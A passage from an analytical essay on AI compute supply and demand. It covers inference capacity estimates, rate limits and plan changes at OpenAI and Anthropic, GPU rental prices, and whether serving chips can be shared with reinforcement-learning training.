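Epoch AI then multiplied the throughput per rack by the number of racks. At the end of 2025 there were about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the newer GB300, together roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. The last two columns below follow from those results. The final column divides Exponential View's estimate of the world's traffic, 5 billion tokens per second, between input and output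 in the same ratio as the request.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips | Chips per million output tokens per second | Chips needed for the world's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 170 | about 94,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 570 | about 110,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 6,800 | about 260,000 |

The chips' output capacity falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest, mostly because longer requests have more input for each output token. Input and output combined fall less than threefold, from about 180 billion tokens per second to 65 billion.

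These results count against the idea that the world is already short of chips. Epoch AI concluded that existing chips could serve every token worldwide with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least at the short and medium lengths. That estimate treated all 5 billion tokens as output. When input tokens are counted as input, the chips have 13 to 36 times the capacity needed across all three lengths.

That surplus is surely an overestimate. It assumes that every chip serves users around the clock, in batches of the best size, and that none is used for research. It also assumes a fairly small model. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token as Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot charges little more than its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to serve as Kimi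 K2.6.

Kimi's price suggests an even bigger correction. A GB200 rack has the peak arithmetic speed of about 180 H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, the rent Denain and Wu used for training runs, the rack would cost about $360 an hour. If it produces 400,000 output tokens per second, a million output tokens should cost about 25 cents, including the cost of processing the input. Moonshot charges $4 and bills input separately. If its price is close to its costs, serving takes about 16 times as many chips as Epoch AI's figures imply. Smaller batches, older chips and periods of low demand could all contribute to the gap. With that correction, the world's traffic would need between 1.5 and 4.2 million GB200-class chips.

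An estimate based on revenue is similar. Exponential View estimates that customers paid providers $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If providers had spent all of it on chips at $2 per H100-hour, they could have rented about 7 million H100e for the quarter. The world had more than 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Paying customers would therefore have used a little under half of the world's AI compute, or less if providers made a profit. Free users and any services sold at a loss would add to this.

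So serving may have needed a few percent of the world's chips in early 2026, or close to half of them. I put more weight on the higher figures because they start from what people paid, but neither calculation shows that the world as a whole had run out of chips.

### Which is growing faster

The case for a coming shortage therefore depends on growth rates. Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, measured by the chips' total arithmetic speed. Their total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year, but in the long run the slower of the two limits how fast capacity grows.

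If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. A 13-fold surplus would disappear in just under two and a half years, and a 36-fold surplus in just over three. If serving takes 16 times as many chips as in Epoch AI's model, the surplus would disappear within nine months, and for long requests there would be no surplus to begin with.

Programmers alone could cause a shortage. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, some of Apple's engineers can spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users spent $300 a day, they would need 4 billion output tokens per second, eight times what the chips can produce at the longest inputs. That estimate assumes everyone reaches the spending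 limit. If they instead used tokens at the same rate as Meta's staff, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second, or only about 40 million at the output share that OpenRouter measured for agents.

Newer data show that growth in chip sales has slowed. The computing power that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The 3.4-fold figure instead describes growth in the total computing power the world has, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate.

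The sales estimates are reasonably solid for Nvidia, the largest seller. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's AI chip revenue by chip prices, then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the later Blackwell chips by October 2025.

Sales growth may also pick up again. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, so part of the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations. Google's supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Together they have as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice the total shipped the quarter before.

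Chips' inference performance has improved faster than their arithmetic speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by operations per second. Li combines this index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power can therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as it could a year earlier.

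That narrows the gap considerably. If demand grows tenfold a year, supply now falls behind by a factor of 2.2 a year. Supply keeps up with traffic on Google's API, which also grew 4.6-fold.

But tokens and capacity would also grow at the same rate if every chip were already busy, so this match is only limited evidence that supply is keeping up with demand. Token counts record what providers served, which may be less than customers wanted. A provider with no spare chips can increase its traffic only as fast as its capacity grows, even if it is turning customers away.

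### How many agents the coming chips could run

In October 2026, Epoch AI analyzed chip supply again, this time starting from memory. Li and Bye (2026) argue in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many GB300-class chips could be supplied by projected shipments of this memory for 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

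The result is 33 to 171 million agents working at once on today's most capable models. With cheap models, the upper limit is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay some of the chips.

At these numbers, a lasting shortage seems unlikely unless people find a great deal for agents to do. The low estimate works out to about one agent, working day and night, for every software engineer in the world, and the high estimate to nearly six. Some programmers already run dozens at a time, so programmers could plausibly use up the lower figure. Using 2 billion would require agents to spread well beyond programming. Li and Bye calculate that agents could easily work more hours than all of America's knowledge workers combined, and they ask in their article's title whether there is work for them.

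### Whether cheaper serving closes the gap

Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold growth is for a fixed model, so it leaves out improvements in models, which are large. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

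One of their examples is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 scored 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from lower profit margins and doesn't free any chips. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are subsidising the whole industry, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

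Even the slower rate, a 4.7-fold (79%) fall each year, would be enough to prevent a shortage if customers were content with the same quality of answer from year to year. With tokens growing tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, the average computing work per token has to fall by 54% a year for supply to keep up with demand.

Many customers want more than that. When a better model comes out, programmers tend to switch to it, and it may well be larger. Epoch AI points out that efficiency lets small models take over work that once needed large ones, but also makes large models good enough for work that nobody gave them before. A company that sells mostly small models gets most of the benefit, while OpenAI and Anthropic probably get much less because their customers pay extra for the newest model.

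Some improvements help every developer by reducing the cost of serving the same model. Chip makers and software companies reported several in 2026, though usually under conditions that suited their products. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's own measurements of its Vera Rubin racks on recorded coding tasks. The racks produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. That is the best case, but even a third of that gain would be far larger than the 1.8-fold improvement in Li's index. Most of the effect on capacity is still to come, since Nvidia had only recently begun to ship the chips.

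Better software can get more tokens from chips already running. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's AI system, Maxwell, rewrote the software for serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 chips. Peak throughput was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and each user got answers twice as fast when over a hundred sessions were running at once. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is from the same family as the most heavily used model on OpenRouter. The gain would probably be smaller for a frontier developer, because its engineers would start from software they have spent years tuning, not from vLLM.

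Cheaper serving also attracts more use. At OpenRouter's latest price elasticity of 1.2, and if prices follow costs, a tenfold fall in the cost of a token leads customers to use about 16 times as many tokens, which raises the total computing work by about 60%. While the elasticity remains above 1, more efficient serving leaves developers with no more chips for research. OpenRouter's figure has been falling quickly and may soon drop below 1, at which point efficiency would free chips.

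## Rate limits, quotas and prices as evidence of a shortage

The limits that AI developers place on their customers are more direct evidence of a shortage than estimates of the world's chip stock, which can't show whether a particular developer has run out. Since 2023 developers have closed plans to new subscribers, capped usage and reduced what a subscription buys, often blaming a shortage of chips. Companies also have other reasons to limit their customers, so it helps to check their explanations against the rental prices of GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells).

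### Limits and closures since 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI temporarily stopped selling ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, because a surge in use after its first developer conference had exceeded its capacity, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI sold no reasoning models at the time, so a popular chatbot was enough to cause a shortage.

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and would offer its new GPT-4.5 model to $200 subscribers before Plus subscribers. A month later he announced temporary limits on image generation, saying the GPUs were "melting". The Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from API customers for part of February, citing a lack of server capacity. It then cut its prices by up to 75% for the hours after midnight in China.

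In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing five-hour ones. It said it did so because some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, while others were sharing accounts or reselling access. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after demand jumped that November, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. The same month, the head of Alibaba Cloud said the company could not install servers as fast as customer demand was growing. Four months later, Alderson found that Alibaba was serving one of its main models on OpenRouter at a median of 6 tokens per second, below the 30 to 60 that Epoch AI measured for leading commercial models.

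Anthropic had the most visible trouble in the spring of 2026. It lowered the default effort setting of Opus 4.6, temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code and turned off prompt suggestions. Alderson writes that Anthropic itself admitted it was degrading its products to free compute. The company's status page showed 98.92% uptime for the Claude website over 30 days, or nearly eight hours of downtime.

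Anthropic then told subscribers that their five-hour allowances would run out faster at peak hours, which are 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew. It also stopped third-party tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion in late 2025 to $30 billion in April, growth that some of its staff called "genuinely hard to forecast".

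GitHub also paused new subscriptions to Copilot, its coding assistant, which runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. GitHub does not train frontier models itself, so a company can turn customers away even when it has no frontier training of its own that needs compute.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's peak-hour cap by saying it would double its own limits, Axios reported. But in April it set new daily limits for Plus subscribers to prevent very long sessions. At about the same time, it launched a $100 plan and doubled that plan's allowance for its coding agent, Codex, until May 31, according to VentureBeat.

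### OpenAI's changes of autumn 2026

OpenAI's next shortage began with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer's desktop much as a person does. OpenAI released it in early September to only a handful of business customers while the company added capacity. Paying subscribers got access soon afterwards, and on September 10 OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan. Existing subscribers kept their accounts, and new ones could still buy the $100 plan. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said the $200 plan put the most strain on its systems, and that ending new sales was the smallest step that would keep access broad.

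The $200 plan went back on sale on September 30 with about half its previous allowance, measured at API prices. OpenAI argued that subscribers would lose less than this implied, because its newer models were cheaper and the plan no longer had a five-hour cap (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). Existing subscribers were due to lose half their allowance on October 30 (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). OpenAI also launched a $500 plan with its fastest service.

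*OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) took the new plans as a sign of scarce compute. But OpenAI reversed the cut within about a month. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, it cancelled the planned reduction, restored the full allowance to people who had bought the smaller one, and doubled the allowances of the $100 and $500 plans. The page gives no reason for the changes. New chips may have arrived, the cheaper models may have freed capacity, or OpenAI may have worried about losing subscribers.

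At the end of October, OpenAI announced another change. From December, subscribers will have one allowance for both ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Quick chat answers will not count towards it. OpenAI expects that most people won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. It had not published the size of the new allowances when 新智元's *ChatGPT要和Codex抢额度了！奥特曼一声令下，12月Token全部合池* (2026) reported the change, and developers worried that the change was a disguised cut. Around the same time, OpenAI capped the number of paid accounts people could use on one device.

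In late November OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its newest models. After the correction, users reached their limits sooner for the same price, as Gupta (2026) explains in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*. OpenAI did not say in its email how much sooner.

### Four explanations for a usage limit

A company may limit usage because it is short of chips, because people resell or abuse accounts, because it wants to stop selling usage below cost, or because it wants customers to move to more expensive plans. These reasons often overlap, but each should produce a somewhat different kind of limit.

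If chips are scarce, usage limits should tighten at busy hours or after a popular launch and ease when new capacity arrives. A shortage should also cause slow service and outages, and might lead a company to refuse new customers who are willing to pay. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's spring measures fit this pattern well. Anthropic's outages are especially useful evidence because a company wouldn't choose to have outages as part of a pricing strategy, although software faults can also cause them.

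Limits aimed at resale or abuse should affect a small number of accounts and stay in place no matter how many chips the company has. OpenAI's device cap is the clearest example. It exempts free, business and education accounts, and OpenAI's terms already prohibit reselling access and sharing passwords. Anthropic's weekly limits are partly aimed at resale too, since the company named it among its reasons. But a person who runs an agent day and night within the rules uses as many chips as a reseller, so the weekly limits also relieve a shortage.

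A company that wants to stop selling usage below cost would restrict the flat-rate plan but keep selling extra usage by the token. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that flat rates worked for earlier internet services because a heavy user cost little more than a light one. With AI, a customer who uses ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. This alone could explain the OpenClaw block, because an agent program can use far more of a subscription than a person typing questions.

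A company can also raise prices by reducing a subscription's allowance and leaving the advertised price unchanged. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* points out that providers can reset these allowances at will, so the real cost of additional usage is the posted price per token. For example, a subscriber on a $200 monthly plan might use all of an allowance worth $2,000 at posted prices. If the company halves the allowance and the subscriber buys the rest at those prices, the monthly bill rises to $1,200. Many subscribers would cut back instead, but either way the company subsidises less usage, and it might do this even with chips to spare.

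When a company tightens limits on a cheap plan while loosening them on an expensive one, it shows that it wants customers to upgrade. OpenAI did roughly this in April, when it set daily limits on Plus and temporarily doubled the Codex allowance on its new $100 plan.

Another example is the $500 plan, whose "Ultrafast" mode uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fast service can require many more chips for the same output. In Epoch AI's uncorrected model of Kimi K2.6, reducing the batch from 870 requests to 100 gives each user text about 42% faster but cuts the rack's total output by 84%. If Ultrafast works this way, OpenAI began selling a service that uses unusually many chips just as it was halving the $200 plan's allowance, and so was giving scarce capacity to the customers who paid most. However, the mode may run on separate, specialised chips, in which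 case it would take little capacity from other subscribers.

### The discount on the $200 plan

The prices of OpenAI's plans suggest that September's cut was partly meant to reduce the subsidy. The $200 plan included 20 times the usage of the $20 Plus plan, so its subscribers paid $10 for each Plus-sized allowance, half the Plus price. VentureBeat called the $100 plan "Pro 5x", which implies five times the Plus allowance, or $20 for each. The table uses the same multiple for September, which is an assumption, and leaves out the temporary doubling in spring.

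| Plan | Before the September cut | With the cut | After the late-October increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, $20 | 1 allowance at $20 | 1 at $20 | 1 at $20 |
| Pro, $100 | 5 at $20 each | 5 at $20 each | 10 at $10 each |
| Pro, $200 | 20 at $10 each | 10 at $20 each | 20 at $10 each |

Halving the allowance on the $200 plan would have removed its bulk discount, making each unit of usage cost the same on all three plans. OpenAI could have wanted this even without a surge in demand. In late October, it instead extended the discount to the $100 plan.

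The discount also helps explain why OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan rather than its $100 plan. The $200 plan gave the most usage per dollar, and a company short of chips would stop selling its cheapest usage first. So the pause is good evidence that chips were scarce, but only at the $200 plan's price per unit of usage. New subscribers could still buy usage through the $100 plan at twice that price.

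The new token quotas are weaker evidence of a shortage, because counting tokens is useful to a company whether or not it has enough chips. Message limits were already a rough measure of compute use. In April, the $200 plan allowed 400 to 2,000 GPT-5.4 messages every five hours when people ran Codex on their own computers, and 1,200 to 7,000 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The ranges are wide because one message might ask for a quick fix and another for an hour of work, a difference that token counts measure more precisely. Exempting quick chat suggests that OpenAI is mainly concerned with the cost of long reasoning and agents.

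### Limits that apply only at peak hours

Anthropic's peak-hour rule is some of the strongest evidence that chips are scarce, because the other explanations, stopping resellers and reducing a subsidy, don't explain why it applies for only six hours a day. Resellers also operate at night, and serving a token below cost loses money at any hour.

But the timing also means that the shortage came and went every weekday. The peak window covers 30 of the 168 hours in a week, or 18%. A hypothetical developer with 100 units of serving chips might face demand for 120 units during the peak window and an average of 60 the rest of the time.

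At peak times, the developer is short by 20 units for 30 hours a week, or 600 unit-hours. In the other 138 hours it has an average of 40 units free, or 5,520 unit-hours. Its spare chip time is therefore about nine times what it would need to serve the usage it refuses, and a third of its serving capacity is free over the week. Its heaviest users would still complain, with good reason, about running out of allowance before midday.

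Alderson guesses that developers use such idle chips to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, though they would rather sell the time to customers. If so, chips bought for the afternoon peak add to research compute at night. How much they add depends on whether the developer can switch them over quickly and whether night-time demand falls that far. Users in other time zones, and agents that work while their owners sleep, keep some of the chips busy.

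Developers can also shift some of the demand to off-peak hours, which lets them serve the same work without buying more chips. DeepSeek's night-time discount encouraged customers to move work that could wait, and Anthropic's rule gives its customers a similar reason. Tech Brew reports that heavy users had begun to plan their working days around peak hours and reset times.

### GPU rental prices

Rental prices are a useful check because they depend on what people pay for chips, not on how an AI developer explains its limits. Epoch AI reported that these prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The rise coincided with Anthropic's spring limits.

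By June the increase was larger. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports that the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. It also reports a 94% rise for Nvidia's newer B200, from $2.63 to $5.10. Cloud companies had sold all the GPU time they offered without a long contract, and buyers of 1,000 GPUs faced waits of 12 to 15 months. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a research note by an unnamed institution, and the article presents the shortage as an opportunity for investors.

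The rise in rental prices for older chips is the strongest evidence of a shortage. Ornn explains that companies commonly write down the value of GPUs because they assume each new Nvidia generation makes the last one obsolete. An H100 should therefore rent for less each year. Its rental price rose 38% instead, which means that customers were taking whatever chips they could find.

Rents still rose the most for the newest chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, so a given amount of computing power cost about a third less on a B200 before the increase, and only about 5% less afterwards. The comparison is approximate because the two rents may be for contracts of different lengths.

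Higher costs explain part of the increase. According to 中财网, cloud companies in China and abroad raised prices for AI computing by up to 34% because of rising supply-chain costs. Memory was one of these costs. Alderson shows the price of one type of ordinary computer memory, made in the same factories as AI chips' memory, rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. This makes new servers more expensive but does not change what an owner paid for an H100 years ago. The owner can charge more only because customers have no cheaper alternative, either because demand has grown or because new chips cost more.

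In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that supply had suddenly exceeded demand in the preceding weeks. This is hard to reconcile with a shortage that gets steadily worse, and it came soon after OpenAI doubled its allowances. But a few weeks of falling rental prices don't prove that the shortage is over, and some of the unsold servers may be unsuitable for a frontier developer.

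Unsold capacity also weakens the argument that inference crowds out training. When every suitable chip is rented, a developer facing a surge in demand can ration users or take chips from research. If servers are unsold, it can rent more. It might still decide that its heaviest subscribers aren't worth the expense, but the reason would be cost rather than a shortage of chips.

### Rationed users and research compute

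Together, the outages, closed plans and rising rents are convincing evidence that Anthropic in the spring and OpenAI in September rationed users because they lacked serving capacity. We can infer much less from them about the compute left for research. Sottiaux wrote in September that OpenAI was "pulling all the levers possible to sustain the demand". That could have included borrowing chips from researchers, but he didn't say so.

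OpenAI may instead have kept those chips for research. If research still used about half of its compute, as in 2025, moving a fifth of that share to serving would have increased serving capacity by a fifth. OpenAI closed the $200 plan to new subscribers for nearly three weeks, but it might have done so whether it kept the chips for research or moved some to serving. It might also have done so because its research chips could not readily serve Astra.

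## Whether the same chips can serve users and train models

OpenAI could have eased its September shortage with research chips only if those chips could run GPT-6 Astra for customers. The third premise of the crowding-out argument is that chips can move freely between research and serving. An H100 performs the same kinds of multiplication whether it is training a model or answering a question, but training and serving differ in how many chips have to work together, how quickly the chips exchange data and how much delay is acceptable.

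### What pretraining and serving need

In pretraining, thousands of chips work on one calculation. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the text. At the end of each step, which typically takes seconds, the groups average the changes they have calculated and start the next step from the same new weights. A single slow group or network link therefore delays every group.

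For a model with a trillion weights, these changes come to about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. *ROSE*, a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, puts the links between an organisation's data centres at 10 to 200 gigabits per second (Gao, Zhao and colleagues 2026). Sending the changes once would take at least 80 seconds over the fastest of these links and nearly half an hour over the slowest. Developers therefore put their training chips in one place and connect them with much faster networks. A run can still span several large sites, because a rich developer can lay many links side by side and some training methods exchange data less often, but chips scattered over many small sites would spend most of their time waiting for data.

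Serving can use smaller groups of chips than training because each copy of a model answers users independently. An operator can put copies wherever there are enough chips to hold one. The chips need plenty of memory for the stored results of long requests, and the operator needs spare capacity for surges. Gao and colleagues examined a day of requests to a Microsoft service and found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic. Within one five-minute window, the busiest second had 4.2 times that window's average.

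Serving chips should also be fairly close to users, because distance delays every reply. A person chatting may notice a delay of a few tenths of a second, but it hardly matters to someone whose agent will work for 20 minutes. The growth of agents has therefore made remote training sites more suitable for serving.

The result is lopsided. A developer can usually serve users from a training cluster, but often can't pretrain on serving chips.

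| Work | Chips that must work closely together | Can it use scattered serving chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | Thousands, for weeks | Rarely |
| Adjusting weights in reinforcement learning | Dozens to thousands, in short bursts | Rarely |
| Small experiments | A few to hundreds | Often |
| Rollouts, synthetic data, internal agents | Enough to hold one copy of the model | Yes |
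| Serving | Enough to hold one copy of the model | Yes |

### What keeps chips from switching

Switching a chip to a different model means clearing its memory, loading new weights and restarting the software, which Gao and colleagues found takes tens of seconds. A developer that lends serving chips to research overnight can easily spare a minute at each end of an eight-hour shift, but switching is far too slow for surges in demand that last seconds. Gao and colleagues tested moving whole chips back and forth between rollouts and a small serving model, with a target of half a second for a request's first token. One request in a hundred waited at least 1.17 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds without the rollouts.

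Partly for this reason, operators tend to keep chips in long-lived pools. Leiphone's *Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* ("Why did Sora lose to Codex?") explains that large models' weights normally stay loaded, so video and language models compete for chips mainly when the operator decides which pool to enlarge. This is the Chinese technology site's own analysis, not OpenAI's account. Taking chips from a pretraining run is even more disruptive, because engineers usually have to save the run, stop it and restart it with a different layout.

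Software is also an obstacle because code tuned for one make of chip runs badly or not at all on another. Anthropic has gone a long way toward removing this obstacle with the software layer described in its prospectus, which spreads work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. According to Forlini, the layer also lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. Such a system could generate rollouts on Trainium chips that customers aren't using. Combining a TPU cluster and a Trainium cluster into one pretraining run would be much harder, and Forlini doesn't report that Anthropic has done it.

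Anthropic's chips are also spread across several places. Forkast, a trade news site, lists Trainium clusters, TPUs, Microsoft's cloud, the Colossus 1 site in Memphis and a planned 133-megawatt site in Norway. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, 133 megawatts would support about 120,000 H100e, and the newer chips planned for Norway should provide more. So single sites are still large enough for substantial training runs. Converge Digest, another trade site, describes connected groups of up to 9,216 Google TPUs, equal to about 21,000 H100e, as suitable for both pretraining and serving.

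Contracts can restrict what a developer does with its chips. The contracts in Anthropic's prospectus run for one to 20 years, Forlini reports, and the company warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs." A training run lasting months is risky on chips whose contract either side can end at short notice. The SpaceX lease has a 90-day exit clause, according to Inter Capital's investor profile *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic could more safely use those chips for serving or rollouts, which it can move elsewhere without losing much work.

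Security rules have become another obstacle. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in the week after the restriction, the allocation of reinforcement learning chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

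These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls come in. Its researchers evidently had other work ready for most of the chips. The figures cover only research, so they don't show how readily OpenAI could switch the same chips to serving users. But they do suggest that switching them would displace research, because few of the chips would otherwise be idle.

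### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but it spends most of its time generating text, as serving does. In each step, the model generates rollouts for a program to score, and then the training chips adjust the weights and send them back for the next round. Only the weight updates need many closely connected chips.

Gao and colleagues measured both stages for two open models with 8 and 32 billion weights. The models practised multi-step tasks in simulated environments, and generating these attempts, called rollouts, took over 70% of the total time. Three quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout stage, and many chips then sat idle until the slowest rollouts finished.

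Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently both because of the waiting and because memory speed, not arithmetic speed, limits decoding. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining reaches 15 to 35% of the chips' peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%. Their appendix has a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

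At the midpoints of the first two ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining, or about four and a half times as much with the appendix's range. The ranges are assumptions for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so developers with better hardware may do better. But a developer that shifts operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning probably needs more chip time, though ordinary serving chips can provide much of it.

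Engineers can recover the wasted time in several ways without borrowing chips that serve users. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the rollout chips keep generating attempts while the training chips work, so neither group sits idle, but some attempts come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system that moves the last unfinished attempts onto fewer chips so the freed chips can start training on completed ones. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and training on the same GPUs, because the two stages strain different parts of the hardware and separate pools leave chips idle whenever one pool is slower.

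### Lending serving chips to rollouts

Gao and colleagues went further and ran rollouts on chips that were serving users at the same time. Their system, ROSE, keeps the serving model and the training model in each chip's memory. Users' requests always go first. For each request that is waiting for its first token, ROSE calculates how long the chip can do something else:

slack = arrival time + allowed delay − current time − expected processing time

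Suppose a request arrived 100 milliseconds ago, must receive its first token within 500 milliseconds of arriving, and needs 150 milliseconds of processing. That leaves 250 milliseconds of slack, which the chip can use for rollouts if no other request is more urgent. When users' requests start to fill the memory reserved for them, ROSE halves the rollouts' share, stops some rollouts on that chip and continues them on others.

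The researchers tested ROSE by replaying the Microsoft traffic on one cluster while training models on another. They compared it with AReaL, an asynchronous system, and with ROLL, the training system ROSE builds on, which used only its own chips.

| | Model with 8 billion weights | Model with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved for training and rollouts | 16 | 48 |
| Serving chips borrowed, at most | 16 | 64 |
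| Training speed relative to ROLL, using GRPO | 1.31× | 1.46× |
| Training speed relative to ROLL, using DAPO | 1.42× | 3.31× |
| Training speed relative to AReaL | 1.44× | 2.69× |
| Wait for first token, slowest 1% of users | 0.34 s (limit 0.5 s) | 0.84 s (limit 1 s) |

Models trained with borrowed chips scored about as well as those trained without them. With GRPO, borrowing up to 16 chips doubled the number available to the smaller model but made training only 31% faster. The speedup was limited because borrowed chips work in the gaps between users' requests and help only with rollouts. The gain was largest with DAPO, which keeps generating attempts until it has enough that differ in score. A single step can produce up to 5.7 times the planned number of attempts, more than a fixed group of chips handles well.

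A developer without spare serving chips could rent spot instances, which are chips that a cloud company offers cheaply but can take back at any time. Gao and colleagues tested this approach with a strengthened version of another system, RLBoost, which generated rollouts 1.41 to 1.48 times as fast as ROLL. ROSE generated them 1.2 times as fast as the strengthened RLBoost, or slightly more. Recovering from interruptions used about 7% of GPU time with spot instances and less than 1% with ROSE.

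ROSE also works between distant data centres, which matters because serving and training chips are often far apart. More than 95% of a model's weights don't change in a given step of reinforcement learning, so ROSE sends only the ones that do. Updating the larger model took 21 seconds over a 200-gigabit link and 89 seconds over a 1-gigabit link. Training continues during the transfer, which slowed it by at most 5% in the researchers' tests. Frontier models are many times larger and would take longer to update, but the transfer happens only once per step of reinforcement learning, which takes minutes, whereas pretraining requires an exchange every few seconds.

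It is less clear that two frontier models could share a chip's memory. *ModelLess* (2026) argues that a second large model takes memory that the serving model needs for long requests. Its system instead lends whole groups of chips to one model at a time. This leaves more memory for users, but switching models takes seconds. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches in full tests.

This objection is stronger when fewer chips share each copy of a model. Eight GB200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. One model the size of Kimi K2.6 leaves about 1 terabyte of that for users' stored results, and a second model would cut the remaining space roughly in half. On a full rack of 72 chips, the second model would take up less than 4% of the memory.

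Gao and colleagues report that serving chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. They measured this by replaying recorded traffic on eight chips with a small model, so it is weak evidence of how busy a frontier developer's chips are. The daily pattern of the Microsoft traffic is a better guide. If a developer has 100 units of compute and reserves half for serving, sized for a peak 1.7 times the average, users would occupy about 29 of the 50 serving units on average. If research could use the other 21, it would have 71 units instead of 50.

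In practice it would gain less, because a developer that rations users at midday has less spare capacity for its size than one that can meet its peak. Even pretraining could gain indirectly, since moving rollouts to serving chips at night would free closely connected research chips for work that can run nowhere else. The lab results show that the method is feasible, but they don't show how much of the shortage it relieves, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published measurements of its gains.

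### Agents that work for the developer

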